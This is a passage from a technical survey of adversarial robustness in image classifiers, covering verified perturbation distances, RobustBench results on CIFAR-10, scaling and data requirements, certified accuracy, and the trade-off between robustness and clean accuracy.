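The 35 cases aren't a random sample either. Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 cases on the adversarially trained network but only 38 on the ordinary one, and those 38 had relatively short distances. If we use the shortest known flip wherever Reluplex ran out of time, the mean distance over all 90 cases is 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. That factor is approximate because more than half of the ordinary network's distances are only upper bounds. Ten images and one pair of networks are enough to prove that adversarial training can widen distances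 substantially, but too few to estimate the typical gain on MNIST, and they provide no evidence about photographs.

The test can also check attacks. In the 35 cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack found flips at a mean distance of 0.042 on the ordinary network and 0.18 on the adversarially trained one, so the attack alone would have indicated a 4.3-fold increase. The proven minimum was on average 12% shorter than the attack's distance on the ordinary network and 11% shorter on the trained one, so adversarial training had moved the flips further away and hadn't just made them harder to find.

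Some of the attack's misses are much larger than the average, though. For one image of a 9 on the trained network, the true minimum distances to a flipped prediction were 21% to 47% shorter than the distances the attack found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled on a more distant flip. It found the nearest flip when the search began with a small step towards that flip, but starting with random steps didn't help much.

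### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

No verifier can compute the robust radius of the large networks that lead the public rankings, so the longest record of progress is the share of test images that networks still classify correctly under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists this robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. As of April 2026, an ordinary network scores 0.0%, Mądry's 2018 network scores 44.04%, and the leading network, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, scores 73.71%.

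Some of the entries in between share a network design, which helps separate the effect of better training methods from that of more data. All the networks below are WideResNets, and the numbers in their names give the depth and then the width.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's own | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 34-10 | None | 53.1% |
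| 2022 | 34-10 | None | 58.0% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 57.1% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Extra data, amount not listed | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.7% |

With the smaller network and only the original images, new methods added 14 points in four years. (The 2019 entry, TRADES, uses a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.) No entry since 2022 has scored higher under those conditions. For the larger 70-16 network, the best entry with synthetic images is 13.5 points above the 2020 entry without them. The 2023 entry scored higher than the second 2021 entry with half as many images, and the title of the 2023 paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, credits the image generator. But the training recipes also changed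 from row to row, so the differences are only a rough guide to what each ingredient contributed.

Small leads at the top of the ranking mean little. A method called MeanSparse, added to the leading network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the method cut this to 73.10% and the combination dropped to second place. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone tested it on altered inputs that had fooled the network it was based on. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, the organisers welcome such outside attacks so that new defences don't become tailored to AutoAttack.

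Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench reaches 42.66% at 8/255, even with 50 million synthetic training images. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a top figure of 62.12%. This figure may be too high because it comes from a MeanSparse network tested only with AutoAttack, and attacks fitted to MeanSparse networks lowered their results on both CIFAR datasets.

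Bunzel also notes that the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's network first on CIFAR-10. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their networks.

The full-curve scores of Scionis and colleagues are a better guide to how much the radius has grown than robust accuracy at 8/255, because within one norm and data set the ratio of two scores is the ratio of two estimated mean radii. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a classifier from the Robustness library, which RobustBench dates to 2019, scores 62.5. The best of the 20 classifiers, labelled C6, scores 87.7, so its estimated mean radius is about 1.4 times as large. All 20 had some kind of robust training, so the scores can't be used to compare it with ordinary training.

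### What more compute can still add

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, from seven generators of different quality, and fitted a formula to the adversarial loss on test images:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is a floor that increasing N or D cannot lower. Worse synthetic images raise both B and E. The fitted floor was 0.56 for one of the better generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

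The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it used. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old network's 267 million parameters. A larger network trained with more compute reached 73.71%. Roughly one point of the 3-point gain over the old record therefore came from dividing compute better between network size and training images, and two came from using more compute. One network reached 71.7% without training on any original CIFAR-10 images, so good synthetic images can replace real ones.

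Further scaling looks unpromising. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to match human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, while their best network took a little over 10^21. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

The plateau is less certain than it sounds because the formula assumes that the loss has a floor. The same team fitted a simple power law, which has no floor. At 10^25 operations it predicts a loss of 0.50, below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 that their two other formulas give for the same generator. No one can tell which is right from networks trained with a ten-thousandth of that compute or less.

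The team's small human study of attacked images gives better evidence for a limit. The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and the team counted 727 of these as invalid because too few judges could still recognise the original class. Some showed no clear object, while others clearly showed an object of another class. Without the 727, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273). Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from invalid images rather than too small a radius. The count of invalid images is rough, because the judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4.

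### Certified gains

A better attack could lower all these figures, but it can't lower certified accuracy, which is therefore the strongest evidence that training widens the radius on photographs. RobustBench includes a small five-layer network from 2020, trained to have provable robustness, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. An ordinary network has at most 0.0%, because AutoAttack changed its prediction on practically every image. Since the first figure is a lower bound and the second an upper bound, no later attack can erase the difference. The two networks also differ in design, but a plain five-layer design is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

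Certified accuracy at 8/255 is much lower than accuracy under attack. The network trained for 8/255 that α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 images had a certified accuracy of 34.6%, only slightly above the 32.24% of the small 2020 network. The leading network's 73.71% is its accuracy under attack and has no such proof. The 2020 network's accuracy under attack was 32.64%, almost the same as its certified accuracy, so a loose proof doesn't explain the low certified figure. For about two thirds of the images, the network is either wrong to begin with or changes its prediction somewhere within 8/255.

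Certified accuracy in ℓ2 is usually measured at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a Lipschitz-constrained network on CIFAR-10's own images and reached 61.7% certified accuracy. The best such network they cite reached 78.1% with a million generated images, which its designers had filtered using a model trained on 940 million images.

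These radii are short. C11, one of the classifiers that Scionis and colleagues tested, still classifies 77.1% of images correctly under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That is about the same share of images at 3.5 times the distance, but without a guarantee that other attacks within that budget would fail.

### How much a gain depends on the norm

Scionis and colleagues tested every classifier in several norms, regardless of the norm it was trained for. The results below come from running their largest attack ensemble against six CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 images for each.

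| Classifier | Trained for | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C6 and C8 are equally robust in ℓ2, but C6 is far more robust in ℓ∞ and C8 is far more robust in ℓ1. C6 is one of the most robust classifiers available in ℓ∞, yet a change of size 12 in ℓ1 defeats it on more than nine images in ten. C16 is the most robust of all 20 in ℓ0 but has no robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

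Training at 8/255 in ℓ∞ doesn't protect C6 against an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12, which is enough to change twelve colour values from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limit, in turn, allows all 3,072 values to move by 8/255, a change with an ℓ1 length of about 96, or eight times the ℓ1 budget.

C10 and C11 are the best pair to compare because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group. Based on the ratios of their full-curve scores, C11's mean radius is 2.6 times C10's in ℓ1 and 1.45 times in ℓ2, but only 0.77 times in ℓ∞.

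Training for one norm can still help in another. An ℓ1 radius of 12 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 12/3,072, or about 1/255, but C8 keeps 35.7% at 8/255, where an ordinary network keeps nothing. Scionis and colleagues didn't test an ordinary network in ℓ1, so it isn't clear how much of C6's 7.8% in that norm is a gain. Results from the small MNIST network suggest that such gains can be slight. Adversarial training more than tripled its mean ℓ∞ distance over all 90 cases but raised its mean ℓ1 distance only from 7.49 to 8.13. Most of the ordinary network's ℓ1 distances are only upper bounds, since Reluplex finished just 6 of its 90 cases in that norm.

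Classifiers trained for the same norm can differ widely in their robustness to another. Two ImageNet classifiers, I1 and I2, were both trained for ℓ∞ and keep 45.3% and 46.1% accuracy at 4/255 in that norm. At an ℓ1 budget of 40, I1 keeps 8.1% and I2 keeps 36.1%. The difference must come from the network's design or the rest of its training recipe, and nobody could have predicted it from the ℓ∞ results. Training against several norms at once doesn't always help either. C9, which was trained this way, does worse than C8 in ℓ1 and no better in ℓ∞.

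### When the radius grows only around the training images

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, but a new image benefits only if the boundary also moves away from it. A network can be much less robust on new images than on those it was trained on. For example, Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network withstood attack about twice as often on its training images as on test images.

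Longer training can widen this gap. Rice and colleagues described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then drops markedly as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the pattern for a ResNet-18 trained with a ten-step attack and tested with a twenty-step one.

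A simple precaution against overfitting is to save the network at regular intervals during training and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of validation images. If researchers choose the version using the test images instead, the reported accuracy will be slightly too high because the choice partly reflects luck on those images. Comparing the best version from a new method with the last version from an older one can also mislead, since the new method may seem to widen the radius when it has only avoided some overfitting.

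To test whether their Lipschitz-constrained networks were too small to be robust everywhere, Prach and Lampert trained two of them for 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10, without the usual random crops and flips. One of them, a plain fully connected network, reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on test images at every radius. These networks are therefore not limited by a lack of capacity to fit the existing 50,000 training images robustly.

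A network large enough to fit its training set robustly may still be too small to be robust on all possible images. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that ReLU networks of reasonable size can robustly fit any finite training set, but that low robust error on new data can require a network exponentially large in the number of input dimensions, even if the classes are well separated and a linear boundary divides them. If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, a network exponentially large in the surface's dimension is enough. Prach and Lampert likewise expect that much larger data sets would need larger networks.

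### Why robustness may need far more data

Prach and Lampert argue that the main shortage is data, and they start from an artificial problem in which accuracy is trivial and robustness is out of reach. It works as follows:

1. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are random, each either +1 or −1.
2. A fixed rule assigns one of two labels to every combination of these coordinates. The rule is completely arbitrary, so knowing the label of one combination reveals nothing about any other.
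3. The last coordinate repeats the label in miniature. It is +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is small, say 0.01.

A classifier that reads only the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but a change slightly longer than 0.01 flips its prediction. Another classifier can ignore the last coordinate, round the others to +1 or −1, and apply the rule. It is also always right, and no change shorter than 1 flips its prediction, so its radius is a hundred times as large.

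Learning a robust classifier takes a lot of data here, because an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero. The label is then known only for combinations of the other coordinates that were in the training data. With d = 17, there are 2^16 = 65,536 combinations, so 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. On the rest, any learning method can only guess and is wrong half the time. Its robust error is therefore at least 0.5 × 98.5%, or about 49%, on average over all possible rules. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed grow exponentially with d.

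This is a worst case, since the difference between a cat and a ship has a pattern and this rule has none. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) gives a milder case, in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud and one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Robustness within a fixed ℓ∞ budget requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, and with far fewer, every method does little better than chance. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, √d is about 55, but the theorem's constants and a logarithmic factor make this at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

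Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier is robust out to an ℓ∞ distance δ, then giving each input the label of its nearest training example reaches 99% robust accuracy at δ/2 with enough data. Their guarantee requires 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits, so the guarantee is useless in practice. The theorem doesn't show that this many examples are necessary, and real images may need far fewer.

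#### Small features that predict the class

The artificial problem depends on a feature that predicts the label well but is small enough for an attacker to erase. To see whether CIFAR-10 has such features, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on only some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Lipschitz network, certified on training images | Certified on test images |
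|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The small components in the third row hold 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can classify 85% of test images correctly from them. Certified accuracy is no better than chance, even on the training images, because a small change to an image can erase these components. The fourth row most closely resembles the artificial problem. The Lipschitz network can use the large components to fit many training images robustly, but the fit doesn't carry over to new images. An ordinary network does well on new images by using the small components.

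These certificates are lower bounds and apply to one type of network, so the method may account for some of the shortfall in robustness. The point about small features still holds, because an attacker can erase them whatever network is used. A robust classifier therefore has to learn from the features that remain.

#### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert then trained on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller ones to keep total compute constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More compute on the same data helped much less, and the gains shrank as compute grew. The 5-point gain applies only at accuracies well between chance and 100%, since the curve flattens near 100% on MNIST and starts out flat near chance on CIFAR-100.

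Going from 50,000 images to 1.05 million is about 4.4 doublings. By the rule, this should add 22 points and raise 61.7% to about 84% if generated images help as much as real ones. The best network they cite reached 78.1%, which suggests that generated images help somewhat less, though the comparison is loose because that network had a different design. When Prach and Lampert added generated images to the training of their own Lipschitz networks and kept the network size fixed, the gains eventually shrank.

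They offer a possible reason for the steady gain per doubling. A network may do better on test images that are close to a training image, and on CIFAR-10 the distance to the nearest training image falls slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of images. From this rate, they estimate that a classifier relying on the nearest example alone would need at least 10^31 images before typical neighbours were about 1 apart in ℓ2. Networks need far fewer images, since they reach 62% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 with 50,000.

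## What a wider radius costs in ordinary accuracy

Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into components and found that an ordinary network gets part of its accuracy from features so small that an attacker can erase them. A network that learns not to rely on those features may do worse on unaltered images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the same network design classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 83.5% after adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

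### A task in which the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each equal to 0.02 times the label plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

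A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, because its noise is fifty times as large as its signal. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the signal at 0.02 but shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. Each weak feature's mean becomes −0.02 times the label, so their average is right only 2.3% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature.

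| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

To get above 95% accuracy on clean data, a classifier has to go against the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the class that the weak features are drawn from in 5% of cases and is wrong each time, while under attack it does so in 95% of cases and is right each time. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so if it follows the strong feature in a fraction q of these conflicts, it loses 5q percentage points of accuracy on clean data and gains 95q points under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error of δ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% clean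 accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%.

More data can't remove this limit, since it holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the limit applies to an artificial task, which images may or may not resemble. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one ignored them. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the well-correlated features, the classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding more features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

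### The reply from class separation

Yang and colleagues object that the two classes in this task overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise in the weak ones has no limit. The theorem also assumes a budget at least as large as the distance between the two class averages, which is 0.04 in the example. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images of different classes are nearly seven times the usual budget apart, which leaves room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

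However, a gap between the images in a data set doesn't prove that the classes themselves are separated. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the artificial task. Any two examples differ greatly in some of their 10,000 noisy features, so the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞, where 4 is a hundred times the attacker's budget. This sample would therefore count as very well separated by the test that Yang and colleagues apply to CIFAR-10, although no classifier for the task can be both 99% accurate and robust. They acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

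Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. In Prach and Lampert's artificial problem, a perfectly accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one needs far more data.

### The explanation from limited data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues start from the fact that people give a slightly altered picture the same label. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and the labels used in adversarial training are correct. But the paper shows that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model less accurate when data are scarce.

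Their example is a linear model with three features, which predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2).

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learning method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 2).
2. Add a second, correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0), with a target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 2).
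3. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5.
4. If the features vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5.

A third example, such as (1, 0, 0) with a target of 1, would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero. If this explanation is right, adversarial training should no longer reduce ordinary accuracy once there is enough data.

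Each position depends on a premise that nobody has fully tested on images. The argument that robustness must reduce accuracy assumes that some information about the label lies only in features the attacker can erase. The counterargument based on separation assumes that the classes themselves, not just the samples, lie more than twice the attacker's budget apart. Raghunathan and colleagues also assume that the altered images keep their labels and that the network is large enough to represent an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues answer the appeal to human vision by noting that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

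Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the drop in clean accuracy shrank as the labelled data grew. Both results can be right if the drop first grows with the data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues that found this pattern for small perturbations, with the drop eventually falling to zero. When the perturbations are large enough to change the correct label, the drop remains however much data there is.

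### Clean accuracy in matched comparisons

Raghunathan and colleagues provide the clearest CIFAR-10 comparison, using the same network design throughout. For the lower half of the table, an ordinary network labelled 500,000 additional images, which they then added to the training set.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
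| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, adversarial training and TRADES became more accurate both with and without an attack, while ordinary training improved only on clean images. The gap in clean accuracy between adversarial training and ordinary training on the same data fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the gap for TRADES fell from 11.2 to 6.7. Comparing adversarial training with the extra images (91.8%) to ordinary training without them (95.2%) gives a gap of only 3.4 points, which understates the loss from adversarial training. The accuracies under attack come from a 20-step search and are probably somewhat too high.

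For much smaller perturbation budgets, Raghunathan and colleagues report that adversarial training with extra unlabelled images was more accurate on clean data than ordinary training on the labelled images alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra images. Their theorem that this method never raises clean error applies only to linear models with no noise and unlimited unlabelled data.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports clean ImageNet accuracy for networks trained with the same recipe at different ℓ2 budgets. The last two columns show the same 50-layer design at twice and four times the usual width.

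| ℓ2 budget in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Twice as wide | Four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 69.2% | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 45.6% | 56.1% | 60.9% | 65.2% |

Ordinary accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, but it falls less in wider networks. At a budget of 3, ResNet-18 loses 16.7 points and the widest network loses 8.2. ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, loses 21.4. The pattern is the same in ℓ∞, where ResNet-18 loses 17.3 points at a budget of 4/255 and the double-width network loses 8.6. Network size therefore probably explains a part of the loss that class overlap and the amount of data would not.

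The double-width network did better with budgets of 0.01 to 0.05 than with ordinary training, by at most 0.3 points. A difference this small could be chance. Even if the gain is real, training with these budgets gives little protection. An ℓ2 change of 0.05, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image, moves each value by about a thirtieth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

There is good evidence that a classifier can gain robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, at least for simple images. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST, with adversarial perturbations of up to 0.1 in ℓ∞. Clean accuracy was 99.51% with ordinary training and 99.48% with adversarial training, a difference of three images in 10,000. Accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 86.0% to 98.0%.

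On Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, the methods that gave more robustness also lost more clean accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, ordinary training reached 93.5% clean accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under attack. Penalising curvature in the loss around each image gave 93.4% and 52.6%, while adversarial training gave 90.3% and 82.3%.

Some of the drop in clean accuracy also comes from overfitting. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random units during training, on SVHN. Without dropout, a method that combines an ordinary loss function with a robust one was 3.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary training. When both used dropout, the gap was 1.5 points, and the robust method's accuracy under attack rose from 51.4% to 55.2%. Better training can therefore reduce the drop in clean accuracy and widen the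 radius at the same time. None of these comparisons includes the large pretrained image models of 2025 and 2026.

### When training on altered images raises accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, the method behind the best-known gain in clean accuracy. It was designed to improve ordinary accuracy rather than to defend against attacks. AdvProp uses one set of batch normalisation layers for clean images and another for altered ones, and shares all other weights. Each of these layers subtracts a feature's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, AdvProp discards the set for altered images.

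On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks smaller than B4 in the same family gained at most 0.4 points, and larger ones gained at least 0.6. The perturbation limits were small, between 1/255 and 4/255, and small networks did best with the smallest limit. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of ResNets by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Training ResNets on the same mixture of clean and altered images, but with shared normalisation, lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while the same method raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.6 points.

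Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, so their gains are not evidence of a wider radius. Other experiments suggest that the network they keep after training has little robustness. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with separate normalisation layers for clean and altered images and a budget of 16/255. With the layers for clean images, its clean accuracy was 0.4 points higher than after ordinary training. With the layers for altered images, it kept 38.3% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack aimed at random classes, close to the 39.2% of a network trained only on altered images.

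Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured both kinds of accuracy for each set of layers. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Normalisation during training | Layers used in the test | Clean accuracy | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Fully separate | For clean images | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
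| Fully separate | For altered images | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Separate means and deviations, shared scale and shift | For clean images | 89.2% | 49.5% | 43.0% |

With fully separate layers, the same network can be accurate or robust, but not both at once. A paper could report 94.9% clean accuracy from one set of layers and 46.2% robust accuracy from the other, but no classifier in the experiment achieved both. The user also has to choose a set for each image, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that the user can't tell at test time whether an image has been altered.

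Under the ten-step attack, the network with shared layers seems almost as robust as the best network in the table, and its clean accuracy is five points higher. However, AutoAttack reduces its robust accuracy to 7.0%. When a network seems to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy, the attack may have failed to find the small input changes that alter its predictions.

The design in the last row of the table improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Compared with the layers for altered images in the fully separate network, it has 6.4 points more clean accuracy and 3.2 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is still 5.7 points below the best clean result. The design failed at a larger budget of 16/255, where its clean accuracy was 86.4% but AutoAttack changed the prediction on every image it had classified correctly.

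Training on rotated and shifted images can raise both clean and robust accuracy, although it involves no norm-bounded radius. Raghunathan and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, and trained on the worst of ten random versions of each. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy on the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Ordinary photographs vary in angle and position, so learning to ignore these changes probably helps with unaltered test images.

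#### Combining an accurate and a robust classifier

Averaging the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one avoids having to guess which images are altered. For example, the average could give the robust classifier a weight of 0.75 and the accurate one 0.25.

- On an altered image, the accurate classifier may put all its probability on the wrong class. If the robust one gives the right class 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, the averages are 0.45 for the right class and 0.40 for the wrong one, so the prediction holds.
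- On a clean image that the robust classifier gets wrong, it may give the right class 0.35 and the wrong one 0.50. If the accurate classifier gives the right class 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, the averages are 0.51 and 0.38, so the combination corrects the mistake.

With these weights, the accurate classifier can overturn a lead of up to one third by the robust classifier. The combination works only if the robust classifier usually leads by more than that when it is right under attack and by less when it is wrong on clean images. The combination may then lose less clean accuracy than the robust classifier alone. Its radius has to be estimated by attacking the average itself, because a change that leaves the robust classifier right can still make the combination wrong if it makes the accurate classifier confidently wrong.

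### How to test a claim of no loss

A paper that claims a wider radius without loss of accuracy has to show both on the same trained network, with the same settings. The comparison with ordinary training should hold the following fixed:

- **Architecture and data.** Both networks should have the same design, image augmentation and extra images, including unlabelled or synthetic ones.
- **Compute.** With five attack steps, AdvProp needs about seven passes per image where ordinary training needs one. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), accuracy fell to 66.8% when AdvProp ran for only 15 passes through the data to fit a limited budget. If equal compute isn't practical, the ordinary network should at least get its best training schedule, and the paper should state the extra cost.
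- **Tuning.** Xie and colleagues tried four attack strengths for each network and reported the best result on the ImageNet validation set. For EfficientNet-B0, the four results ranged from 77.1% to 77.6%, so the choice alone could account for part of a small gain. Researchers should choose settings for both methods on separate images.

Clean accuracy also varies between training runs, because each run starts from different random weights and uses the images in a different order. Each method therefore needs several runs with different random seeds. Before running them, the researchers should fix the largest drop in accuracy they would accept, such as 0.5 percentage points. A claim of no loss in accuracy then means that the data rule out a larger drop.

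#### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Many papers compare two average accuracies, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that accuracy did not fall. The invented results below, from five runs of each method, show the problem with that conclusion.

| Training | Clean accuracy in five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1, 95.6, 94.9, 95.9, 94.5 | 95.0 | 0.75 |
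| Adversarial | 93.2, 95.0, 94.4, 95.1, 93.3 | 94.2 | 0.91 |

Accuracy falls by 0.8 points on average. The standard error of this difference is √(0.75²/5 + 0.91²/5) ≈ 0.53, so the drop is 1.5 standard errors from zero. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the drop is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

With five runs per method, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors, or 1.2 points, on each side of the estimated 0.8-point loss. It runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.0, so the data are compatible with no loss. If the researchers had set a limit of 0.5 points on the loss, they could not claim to have met it.

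The right test is whether the upper end of the interval for the accuracy loss is below the limit. A statistically significant loss can pass this test. If the limit is 0.5 points, an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 points passes even though it is entirely above zero. The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. If both methods had a standard deviation of 0.2 points instead, five runs of each would give an interval of about 0.3 points on either side of the average loss, so an average loss of up to 0.2 points would pass.

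More runs don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Suppose that exactly one of two networks is right on 600 of 10,000 test images. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √600/10,000, or 0.24 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends roughly half a point in each direction. To show that the difference is at most 0.5 points on new images, not just these 10,000, researchers would usually need a larger test set.

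#### Accuracy by class

Yang and colleagues warn that average accuracy can hide losses in rare classes. If a class makes up 2% of the test images and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. Small gains in the other classes could cancel out that drop.

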